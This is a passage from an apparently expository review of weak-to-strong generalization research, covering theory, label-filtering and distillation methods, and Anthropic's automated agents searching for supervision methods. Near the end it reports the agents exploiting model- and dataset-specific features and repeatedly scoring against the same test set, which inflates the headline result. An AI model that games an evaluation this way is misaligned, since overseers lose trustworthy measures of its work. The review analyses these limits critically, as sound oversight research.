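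The inequality held up fairly well on real data. In one experiment, eight small models that predict molecular properties each supervised a larger one. The student with the lowest value of supervisor error minus misfit was also the best of the eight, but its error was 1.07, while the simple formula predicted 0.90 or less. The formula was therefore more useful for choosing a student than for predicting its error. Using it also requires some correct answers, to calculate the supervisor's error.

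The first theorem left out classification, which made up most of the original experiments. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to a family of measures called Bregman divergences, which have their own version of Pythagoras' theorem. The family includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes/no question where the student gives probability p and the supervisor q, the student has to minimise

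p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This objective puts the student's probability first in the KL divergence, whereas ordinary training on weak labels puts the supervisor's first. With this order, the student's cross-entropy loss against the truth is lower than the supervisor's by at least the KL misfit between them.

However, standard classifiers do not form a convex set, because averaging the probabilities from two of them does not generally give a third of the same kind. Mulgund and Pabbaraju get around this by training a weighted mixture of k classifiers, which adds an error term that shrinks as 1/√k. They used k = 100 and had the smallest GPT-2 model supervise three larger ones on four language datasets. The students always had a lower test loss than the supervisor, and larger students had more misfit and lower loss. But the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, largely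 because even the strong models could not represent the true answers exactly.

A lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers. Suppose a supervisor is 99% confident in a wrong answer and its student is only 60% confident in it. The student has a much lower loss on that question, but its answer is still wrong.

### What pretraining contributes

All these results assume that the student already has a good representation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study what happens without one in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their model, the right answer depends on a single direction in d-dimensional space, and the student has to turn its own direction towards it. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions typically has a correlation of only about 0.01 with the right one. If the target is hard enough and the number of examples is proportional to d, training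 from a random start makes essentially no progress when d is large. This is true even with correct labels, so the student ends up worse than its weak supervisor.

Pretraining supplies a *warm start*. It picks up the direction along which the unlabelled data vary most, and if that direction is close enough to the right one, the student begins in a region where the weak labels can guide it. If r is the student's distance from the truth, the pull towards the truth in this region is at least

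μr² − φr,

where μ reflects how steeply the loss curves and φ limits how far the supervisor's bias can distort the training signal. The expression is positive as long as r is greater than φ/μ. With μ = 1 and φ = 0.2, the student is sure to be pulled closer until it is within 0.2 of the truth, after which the supervisor's bias may cancel the pull. Performance therefore improves early and then levels off.

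For the three functions that Yao and colleagues calculated, the provable region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around the right direction, though in simulations the region reached about 50 degrees. They also tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of the Pythia and OLMo language models. Weak-to-strong training failed on early checkpoints, then fairly abruptly began to work on later ones. It worked better on checkpoints where concepts corresponded more cleanly to directions in the model's activations.

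The checkpoint results are probably better evidence than the theorem for the importance of pretraining. The theorem assumes targets that are too hard to learn from scratch, so it partly presupposes the need for pretraining. Other theorists have shown that a student can outperform its supervisor without pretraining, given strong regularisation or a suitable architecture.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, model elicitation more directly. Their student is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each of several tasks. For each task, pretraining has narrowed the relevant feature down to a small subspace but has not identified its exact direction. A supervisor that specialises in one task then provides the labels. Awano and Suzuki prove that the student can find the direction from roughly s^1.5 examples, where s is the dimension of the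 subspace. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a subspace of 100 dimensions requires 1,000 examples, however large the full space is.

This explains precisely how weak labels can elicit what a student already knows, but it does not show the student outperforming its supervisor on the supervisor's own task. The supervisor's error limits how closely the student is guaranteed to find the direction. The student's advantage over its supervisor is its other abilities, and a further theorem shows that training preserves these if the other tasks have enough neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct function, by contrast, can erase features that resemble the target.

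That comparison overstates the benefit of weak labels. The weak-to-strong procedure protects the other features by drawing its inputs mostly from the relevant subspace and transforming the supervisor's outputs before training on them. A developer could presumably make the same two changes with correct labels. The experiments used only synthetic data.

### When the student copies the supervisor

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, reach a much more negative conclusion about training directly on weak labels, which they call naive fine-tuning. They treat a strong model as a mixture of many ways of responding, or concepts. The weak supervisor demonstrates the right concept, but with mistakes. In their main example, the concept is talking like a pirate. They told a small model, Falcon-7B, to answer as a pirate and asked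 who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered in good pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

The student should pick up the style without the mistakes. In the mathematical version, it fits the weak labels while a penalty of strength η holds it near the original strong model. If B is the supervisor's squared bias and B₀ is that of the original model, which is not yet a pirate, the student's expected error is at least

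B/(1 + η)² + η²B₀/(1 + η)²,

plus a term that is never negative. With no penalty, the student inherits all of the supervisor's bias. With a very large one, it stays as it was. At η = 1 it keeps at least a quarter of each, and no amount of weakly labelled data removes them. The result does not rule out a student that beats its supervisor, but it does rule out one that approaches the truth.

This is compatible with the misfit inequality. The student in this model can represent any linear function, including the supervisor's. Without a penalty, it can therefore copy the supervisor perfectly, so the misfit is zero and the inequality does not guarantee any gain. The two papers disagree about which case is closer to real fine-tuning.

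Copying was a serious problem in the experiments of Somerstep and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on Falcon's pirate answers and then asked it for words that rhyme with "instruct". Its reply offered help in pirate language but contained no rhymes, although the original model could answer the question. On two sets of mathematics problems, with three different supervisors, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on weak labels never improved the model and often made it substantially worse.

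One remedy is to improve the labels before training. The strong model sees some weakly labelled examples in its prompt, infers what they have in common and answers the remaining questions again. It is then fine-tuned on the new answers. Given examples in pirate speech, GPT-3.5 answered "Paul Newman" and still sounded like a pirate. In theory, this method resembles the projection in the misfit inequality, but it projects onto a smaller set. That set contains only mixtures of behaviours the strong model already has, which exclude the supervisor's mistakes. Refined labels improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance in mathematics, but the gains for the stronger GPT-4o-mini were limited.

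Part of the disagreement with more optimistic work is about the baseline. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalisation has occurred only if the student beats the strong model as it was before any weak supervision. A developer deciding whether to train at all would care about this comparison. It is also a harder test for their models than for most of OpenAI's, because GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they used, had already been trained to answer questions. Training it on weak labels could therefore elicit less untapped ability and do more damage to the ability it already showed.

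### When the data do not match

The examples that the supervisor labels can matter as much as the supervisor. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies tasks where an irrelevant feature usually goes along with the right answer. For example, in photographs, cows tend to be on grass and camels in deserts. A cow in a desert belongs to the minority group, and a model that relies on the background will tend to misclassify it.

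Let a be the minority group's share of the data that trained the supervisor, b its share of the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student, and e its share of the test data. Liu and colleagues derive exact formulas for both models' errors in a regression setting. In the simplest case, the two models represent backgrounds in completely different ways and unlabelled data are plentiful. The student's gain is then proportional to

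k + m[(e − a)² − (b − a)²],

where k is the number of background features mixed into the supervisor's representation and m measures how sharply the groups differ. The gain is largest when b equals a, and it shrinks with the squared difference between them. Errors that the supervisor makes on the two groups partly cancel at the proportions it trained on, so a student that ignores the background averages them away. At other proportions they cancel less well.

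Suppose the minority group makes up 40% of the supervisor's training data, 10% of the unlabelled data and 50% of the test data. The expression becomes k + m(0.01 − 0.09), or k − 0.08m. If m is greater than 12.5k, the student does worse than its supervisor, and more unlabelled data will not help.

Balancing the unlabelled data can therefore reduce the student's gain. Liu and colleagues confirmed this on four image datasets with various pairs of pretrained vision models. When the supervisor had trained on unbalanced data, the student's average gain was positive if the unlabelled data were equally unbalanced, and fell as those data became more balanced. When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, a larger minority share in the unlabelled data helped the student.

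A proposed second round of training does not require knowing which group an example belongs to. It keeps only the examples on which the student is most confident and uses a loss that penalises confident disagreement with a weak label less heavily. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative gains ranging from about 4% to 12% across the datasets. When the supervisor's data were unbalanced and the unlabelled data balanced, part of the benefit arose because the confident examples included fewer from the minority group, which brought the student's data closer to the supervisor's skewed proportions. Even so, accuracy on the worst-performing group usually rose as well.

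### Accuracy as a guide to choosing a supervisor

If a student inherits only some of its supervisor's errors, the most accurate supervisor is not necessarily the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for linear students. When training amounts to a projection,

student error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent,

where A is the error that the student would have even with correct labels.

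In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This can happen if A is 2 and the supervisor's error consists of a large part, 4, and a small part, 1. A student that inherits only the small part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, and one that inherits only the large part has an error of 2 + 4 = 6. A developer who weights several supervisors by their accuracy can therefore do far worse than the best weighting, because those weights might nearly discard a supervisor whose large errors the student would filter out.

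Unlabelled data also cannot settle the choice in general. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors, the students and all the disagreements between them are identical, and only the unseen truth differs. In both, the student's misfit with the first supervisor is 1. In the first situation the student does worse than that supervisor, with an error of 4.25 against 3.25. In the second it does better, with an error of 8.25 against 11.25. The misfit inequality fails in the first situation because the student cannot represent the truth, and the unlabelled data do not reveal this.

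A limited number of correct labels can settle the choice. The number needed depends on how noisy the labels are and on how many differences between the candidate students remain unsettled, which is always fewer than the number of supervisors. It does not grow with the size of the student's representation. Li and Cai prove this only for students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels they are trained on, which excludes fine-tuning a whole network. Outside this setting, a developer with a few trustworthy answers should probably still use them to compare the students that different supervisors produce, rather than to rank the supervisors.

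## Methods that get more out of weak labels

Plain fine-tuning relies on the student happening not to copy some of its supervisor's mistakes. Researchers have tried to do better by adding other information, such as the student's own predictions or correct answers to related questions. The usefulness of these methods depends largely on whether that information would still be available when a person supervises a student that knows more than any person.

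### Letting the student disagree

The auxiliary confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no data beyond the weak labels. Let q be the supervisor's probability that an answer is correct and p the student's. The student's *hardened* prediction, h, is 1 if p is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss is

(1 − α) · CE(p, q) + α · CE(p, h),

where CE is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary fine-tuning and α sets how much the student's own view counts. This is equivalent to training on a single mixed target, (1 − α)q + αh.

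Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, the student gives it 80%, and the threshold is 0.5, so h is 1. With α at 0, the target is 0.3, and training lowers the student's estimate towards the supervisor's. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and training raises the student's estimate slightly. The target is above 0.5 when α is above about 0.29.

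Burns and colleagues started α at 0 and raised it steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This gave the student some time to learn the task from the weak labels before its own predictions counted. They also adjusted the threshold in each batch so that exactly half of the examples fell above it, because half of the answers in these datasets were correct. This adjustment usually made little difference but helped considerably in a few settings. It is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

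The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Students trained with it copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, and in a few settings they agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had trained on.

The benefit depended on a large gap between supervisor and student. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss, and EleutherAI found no significant gain across its fairly small gap. The loss also helped little or did some harm on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. It reinforces whichever answer the student already favours, right or wrong. Burns and colleagues tried many other ways to discourage copying, including stronger weight decay, dropout and a penalty for answering paraphrased questions differently, none of which brought a real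 improvement.

### Smaller steps and practice on relevant text

Burns and colleagues tried a simple form of bootstrapping on chess puzzles. They placed two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the student, and each model labelled new puzzles to train the next larger one. Student accuracy kept rising as the size gap between supervisor and student grew, whereas it had levelled off when the supervisor trained the student directly. The largest students gained most.

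In preliminary tests, chains brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. This is roughly as expected, since chess was the only setting where PGR clearly fell as the student grew, and so the only one where smaller steps could help much.

*Generative fine-tuning* worked better for reward modelling. Before showing the student any weak labels, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the text of the conversations in the comparison data, including both good and bad responses, with no indication of which ones people had preferred. This is meant to make the relevant distinctions more prominent inside the model, much as training on online reviews leads a model to represent sentiment clearly.

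PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had done the same practice. It reached about 30% to 40% when the researchers also used ground truth to choose when to stop training. However, people or stronger models may have written some of the responses, so the student may have learned something about quality from the text itself. A developer training the strongest model would have no stronger model to write such responses.

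### Choosing which labels to trust

The simplest filter keeps only the labels that the supervisor is most confident about. Burns and colleagues found that keeping the top 5% to 20% helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, select weak labels using the supervisor's internal activations instead of its stated confidence. The supervisor first answers questions whose correct answers are known. A small neural network, the *trust function*, learns to predict whether each answer is right from the activations at its last token. The researchers then use the trust function to score weak labels on new questions and train the student on the highest-scoring ones. For general knowledge, they trained the trust function on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and used it to filter labels for five other datasets.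 About 98% of the labels they kept were correct.

The table gives accuracy for some of the model pairs. Each training run within a row used the same number of examples.

| Task | Supervisor → student | Untrained student | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B → 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
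| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B → 4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B → 13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure progress from the untrained student's score, not the supervisor's. This is sensible here because the untrained Qwen3-14B scores 79.4% on general knowledge and its supervisor 52.6%, which would count as a PGR of 78% before any training. By this stricter measure, filtering raised the share of the available improvement that OLMo2-13B achieved from 12% to 96% on general knowledge, but only from 70% to 76% on chess.

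On chess, Qwen3-14B did better when trained on filtered weak labels than on correct ones. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official answers, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. The advantage therefore came mostly from the choice of puzzles, which a developer who had the correct answers could also make. The trust function favours easier puzzles, which explains some of the gain for smaller students but not for larger ones.

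Chains also helped more when the labels were filtered. With filtering, a chain of Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters reached 48.2% on chess, compared with 44.1% for training directly on the smallest model's filtered labels. Without filtering, the chain added only one point, from 38.1% to 39.1%.

A developer still has to decide how many labels to keep. If a fraction r of n checked labels above some threshold turn out to be wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error rate above that threshold is no more than

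r + √(log(1/δ) / 2n).

For example, if 4% of 500 checked labels are wrong, the true error rate is below about 9.5% with 95% confidence. In the researchers' demonstration, limiting wrong labels to 10% meant keeping only 16% of the pool. The guarantee strictly covers only a threshold fixed in advance, and is weaker if a developer tries many thresholds and picks one that passes.

Trust functions become less reliable when the format of the task changes, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. They also need the supervisor's activations. This is a serious obstacle to the original purpose, because developers can't read a human labeller's activations and would have to judge people's labels in some other way.

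One alternative is to ask what the student knows. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use a separate dataset with correct answers to teach the student to predict whether it will get a question right. Where it gives itself more than an 80% chance, its own answer becomes the training label. Elsewhere the weak label stays, but moves slightly towards the labels of similar questions:

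new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of the other labels,

with the most similar questions weighted most heavily. A weak label of 0.3 whose neighbours average 0.9 becomes 0.36.

They compared this with other methods using GPT-2 itself as the supervisor and Qwen-14B as the student. PGR was as follows:

| Dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
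| SciQ (science questions) | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 21% | 27% | 35% |

The confidence loss failed badly on BoolQ, where it pushed the student's accuracy below its supervisor's. Plain fine-tuning had left the student only one point more accurate than the supervisor, so the loss was reinforcing predictions that were hardly better than the labels. The selective method relies on the student's predictions only where they are likely to be right, but it still reached just 69% on BoolQ, against a ceiling of 90%.

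Most of the benefit seems to come from the student's own answers. With a stronger supervisor, PGR on CosmosQA was 45% for the full method, 38% without the smoothing and 21% without the student's answers, no better than plain fine-tuning. The method is weakest on questions that the student answers wrongly with high confidence, because those wrong answers enter training as trusted labels.

Agreement between supervisors can also be used to filter weak labels. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, train a model to grade individual steps of biological reasoning, which experts rarely have time to check. They sort the weak labels into four groups by whether several automatic graders agree on a step and whether the graders also tend to agree on similar steps. They select about equally from each group so that easy cases of agreement don't dominate. Agreement is a limited guide,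 though, because all the graders can make the same mistake.

### Several supervisors on unfamiliar data

Supervisors make more mistakes on unfamiliar material, as a radiologist might with scans from a new kind of machine. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) simulated this by having an image classifier label photographs affected by 19 kinds of corruption that were absent from its training data. For 11 of the 19, the student trained on those labels did worse than its supervisor.

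RAVEN uses several supervisors and learns how much to rely on each. Each item's label is a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions. The student first trains with equal weights, and only on items where all the supervisors agree. Training then alternates between adjusting the student to fit the weighted labels and adjusting the weights to fit the student's predictions.

The weighting is somewhat circular, because it could favour whichever supervisor most resembles a half-trained student. The initial training on easy items reduces that risk. In most cases the most accurate supervisor received the highest weight, although the procedure had no information about the supervisors' accuracy.

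Jeon and colleagues tested RAVEN on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from other years. Average PGR was 1.8% for plain training, 10.4% for an equal average of three supervisors and 16.1% for RAVEN, so averaging accounted for more than half of the improvement. Results were better on Amazon reviews by new reviewers, where PGR for one pair of Llama models rose from 11% to 75%, although the performance gap between those models was only four percentage points.

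In the main experiments, the supervisors differed only in the random seeds used to train them. Human labellers vary more, which might make weighting more useful. But they can also share a misconception, and weighting cannot correct an error that every supervisor makes.

### Labels from consistency alone

Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do without the weak supervisor altogether. Their algorithm, *internal coherence maximization*, searches for a set of labels that makes sense as a whole to the pretrained model. It scores a candidate set by

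a × (sum of log P(label of one example | all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions),

where a is a constant. The first part is high when the model can easily predict each label from the rest. A contradiction would be, for example, marking two solutions to the same mathematics problem as correct when they give different answers.

The search starts with a few randomly labelled examples. At each step, the model labels another example with the examples labelled so far in its prompt, and the algorithm repairs any contradictions. The algorithm keeps changes that raise the score and, early on, some that lower it, so that it does not get stuck with a poor set of labels. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

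This method matched fine-tuning on correct labels and beat fine-tuning on crowd workers' labels on tasks such as checking solutions to school mathematics problems and judging whether answers are truthful. These results are strong evidence that elicitation sometimes needs very little external supervision.

The method works only if the intended distinction is already salient to the model. When Wen and colleagues tested it on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than chance, because nothing in the unlabelled poems pointed to that preference. The examples also have to fit into one prompt, which rules out very long inputs. Finally, a set of labels can be coherent but wrong, since a model that has absorbed a popular misconception might predict labels based on it as easily as correct ones.

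### Transferring what training changed

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute for large models because they have to generate so many practice answers. Several groups in 2026 therefore trained a small model this way and tried to transfer the improvement to a larger one.

A common way to do this is *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own answers and learns to match the other model's probabilities at each token. This works badly if the student is already better than the other model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to match a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 51.3%. The student's score fell to about 50%.

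Their own method, Direct-OPD, transfers the difference that reinforcement learning made to the small model. Let b and a be the probabilities that the small model gives to a response before and after training. If training maximised a reward r, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, then at the optimum

log(a/b) = r/β − a constant for each prompt.

The change in the small model therefore contains the reward it trained on, up to scale. Direct-OPD uses log(a/b) as a reward for the student, with a penalty of strength c that holds the student near its own starting point s. The ideal result is proportional to

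s × (a/b)^(1/c).

Suppose a solution can continue in two ways, and training raised the small model's probability for the better one from 20% to 40%. The ratio is 40/20 = 2 for the better continuation and 60/80 = 0.75 for the other. If the student starts at 50% for each and c is 1, the weights are 1.0 and 0.375. Its probability for the better continuation then rises to 73%, whereas copying the small model would have lowered it to 40%.

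Direct-OPD raised the 7-billion-parameter student to 63.1%. It also improved Qwen3-4B from 72.5% to 77.6% and Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3% to 58.3%. The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 chips, not counting the reinforcement learning on the small model.

The signal is unreliable when both versions of the small model assign low probability to the student's text. Long answers seem to make this worse. In one comparison, training on answers of up to 6,000 tokens gave 45.6%, while a limit of 2,000 gave 48.8%. A higher reward also did not always mean better answers, so the penalty has to keep the student from maximising the reward alone. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) and *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) develop more selective versions of the method.

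*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a target for the student by adding the difference between two small models' raw token scores to the scores of the student's original version. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (2026) derives the same construction as the exact solution of a penalised objective like that of Direct-OPD. When the two small models were a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B improved from 17.0% to 51.8% on four sets of competition problems, compared with 46.5% for ordinary on-policy distillation. But the trained small model scored 48.8%, so on these problems it was much stronger than the student was before distillation.

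A better test of weak supervision used two untrained models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, both worse than the student. The difference between them still raised the student from 17.0% to 23.0% in mathematics and from 57.6% to 58.8% in programming.

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, give the small model a more limited role. The student does its own reinforcement learning, with a program checking its answers. Let g be the update that this training calls for and d the direction in which the small model changed, scaled to length 1. The student's update becomes

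g + λ(d · g)d,

which stretches the part of g that lies along d. If g is (3, 4), d is (1, 0) and λ is 1, the new update is (6, 4). When g is zero the update is still zero, so the small model can speed up learning but cannot set a goal of its own. Students needed 33% to 67% fewer updates to reach the small model's level than with a standard method, and then continued past it.

*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the strong model unchanged. A specially trained small model and the strong model take turns adding to a chain of reasoning, and the strong model gives the answer. On 96 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, this raised the accuracy of the large model Kimi K2.6 by 11.5 points. Part of that gain may come from an explicit prompt for an answer when the reasoning runs too long, which the model working alone did not get. Qwen3-4B's accuracy changed little, by −0.8 points in mathematics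 and +1.6 in logical reasoning, and small models without the special training lowered it in both.

Apart from the comparison of two untrained models, these results rely on tasks with checkable answers. They mainly address the cost of training, because the small model had already learned from a reliable reward. If it had instead learned from flawed human ratings, log(a/b) would reflect their flaws, and the student would learn those too.

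## AI agents that search for weak-to-strong methods

Finding a better weak-to-strong method is slow, and many plausible ideas fail, as most of EleutherAI's did. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as agents to search for methods that raise PGR.

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. Both are small enough for a fine-tuning run to take less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses is better. This is close to the reward modelling task on which Burns and colleagues had almost never recovered more than 20% of the gap. The test set combined held-out items from the training datasets with items from two other collections. The researchers reserved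 two more tasks for testing transfer, which were to judge whether mathematics solutions and computer programs are correct.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods. These were ordinary training on weak labels, training on only the confident labels, unsupervised elicitation from the student's own predictions, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. The best PGR they achieved on chat preferences was 0.23.

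Each agent then worked in its own sandbox, with code for these baselines, a forum for sharing findings and a store for sharing code. The sandboxes contained no ground-truth labels for the student's training data or the test set. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned their PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97. The search cost about $18,000.

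The comparison with people somewhat favours the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also used only four known methods, while the agents could start from those methods and invent others. The result is good evidence that a large, cheap search can add a lot to a week of human work, but weaker evidence that the agents are better researchers hour for hour.

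### Tuning for consistent answers

Wen and colleagues describe five of the discovered methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The best of the five uses the fact that swapping the order of two responses should not change which one is better. It works as follows:

1. The untrained student reads every pair of responses in both orders. A simple probe on its hidden states (its internal activations) looks for a direction that gives opposite readings when the responses swap places. This technique is called contrastive consistency search. The method fits a probe to each layer and keeps the one with the lowest loss.
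2. The probe sorts the pairs into two groups, but nothing in the activations indicates which group means "the first response is better". The method chooses the reading that agrees with the majority of the weak labels.
3. Each training example gets a weight. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is the lower one multiplied by a small number. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 and a multiplier of 0.1, the weight is 0.9 if they agree and 0.07 if they don't.
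4. The student trains on the weak labels for one pass, seeing the heavily weighted examples more often.
5. A random search then adjusts a small set of added parameters. It tries a small random change and its exact opposite, compares how well each does on 200 unlabelled training examples, and moves towards the better one.

The score in the last step uses no labels. Let p be the student's probability that the first response is better, and p′ its probability for whichever response comes first after the swap. The score for one pair is

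(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|.

The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence. A student with p = 0.8 and p′ = 0.3 scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A student that gives 0.8 to whichever response comes first scores only 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the search moves away from position bias. The method repeats the whole procedure with 16 random seeds and combines the resulting predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

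The weak labels only determine which way to read the probe and give the student one pass of training, after which the method relies on the student's own consistency. This makes it closer to elicitation than to generalising from flawed labels, and it has a similar weakness to other forms of unsupervised elicitation. A student that always preferred the longer response could get a perfect consistency score, because length does not depend on the order of the responses. The method should therefore work only if the weak labels and the student's existing representations already track quality. Combining 16 models also tends to improve accuracy regardless of the labels, which may explain part of the 0.93.

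### Estimating when the supervisor is wrong

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and calculates a corrected one. It first asks the untrained student to choose between the responses, using several prompt wordings, each with the responses in both orders. The average of these answers is a first estimate, π, of the probability that response A is better.

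The method then models the supervisor's errors. Let t be the probability that the supervisor picks A when A really is better, and f the probability that it picks A when B is better. If the supervisor picks A, Bayes' rule gives

P(A is better) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Suppose the untrained student gives A a 30% chance of being correct, but the supervisor picks A. If, on such items, the supervisor picks A 90% of the time when A is correct (t = 0.9) and 10% of the time when it is wrong (f = 0.1), the corrected probability is 79%. If the supervisor picks A 60% of the time whether or not A is correct (t = f = 0.6), its label is uninformative and the probability stays at 30%.

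Estimating t and f doesn't require ground-truth labels. The supervisor picks A with total probability πt + (1 − π)f, and the method looks for the values of t and f that make the supervisor's labels most likely. These values vary between items, depending on the supervisor's confidence, the student's average preference, how much that preference changes with the wording, and whether the student and supervisor agree.

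The student next trains on the corrected probabilities. The method then uses the student's new predictions, instead of those it made before training, to re-estimate the supervisor's errors and correct the labels again. It runs two rounds of this procedure, which is known as expectation–maximisation (EM). The initial estimate matters a great deal, because if the untrained student's predictions don't clearly favour one label over another, the method has little to correct the labels with.

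Some of the methods the agents discovered were much simpler. One trained the student for two passes on the half of the data where the supervisor was most confident, then for three passes on all the data at half the learning rate. It reached a PGR of 0.68, compared with at most 0.23 for the researchers' own tuned baselines, which included training on confident labels.

### Why different starting directions helped

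Anthropic gave each of the nine agents a different but deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. A second team of nine agents, given no starting directions, improved more slowly and finished with a lower PGR, though it was still almost triple the human baseline.

To see why, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, ensembles or data filtering. They then measured how evenly the agents were spread across the families at each point, using the entropy

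−Σ s log₂ s,

where s is the share of agents working in a family. Entropy is 0 when all nine agents are in the same family and about 3.2 bits when each is in a different one. Without assigned directions it fell quickly, as the agents converged on a few approaches, particularly self-training. Copies of one model probably tend to have the same first idea, and a shared forum then gives them the same results to build on. Different starting points delay this for long enough to test less obvious ideas.

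More detailed guidance did harm in smaller trials during development. Agents with a fixed sequence of steps went straight from a plan to a full experiment, whereas agents without one often ran a small test of the main assumption first. Lists of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also worked badly, because they again concentrated heavily on self-training and committed the agents to ideas that early results would have ruled out. The comparison of starting directions used only one full team per condition, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

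### Whether the methods transfer

The search depended on ground truth, which developers supervising a superhuman model would not have for the tasks they cared about. They would have to search on tasks with known answers and hope that the winning methods also worked on the others. The transfer tests are therefore more important than the 0.97 result.

Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and code, retuning the settings but not changing the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. They attribute this failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. Retuning makes the test slightly too easy, since a developer without ground truth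 would struggle to tell which settings were best.

The researchers then tried the EM method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels, the step the method depends on most. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences badly. They asked only for a one-token choice between A and B and did not let the model reason first.

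The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the effect vanished in production. That is a fair description of this one trial, which did not test the strongest method. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the "most effective", but the technical report identifies it as the EM method, whose PGR of 0.78 was well below the best. A method that relies less on the untrained model's stated preferences might have done better. Still, Anthropic has no positive production result, and it acknowledges that the agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and datasets they work with.

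### How unlimited scoring weakens the 0.97

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and every PGR was calculated on the same test set as the headline result. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Once a score has guided the choice of a method, it is no longer an independent measure of that method's quality.

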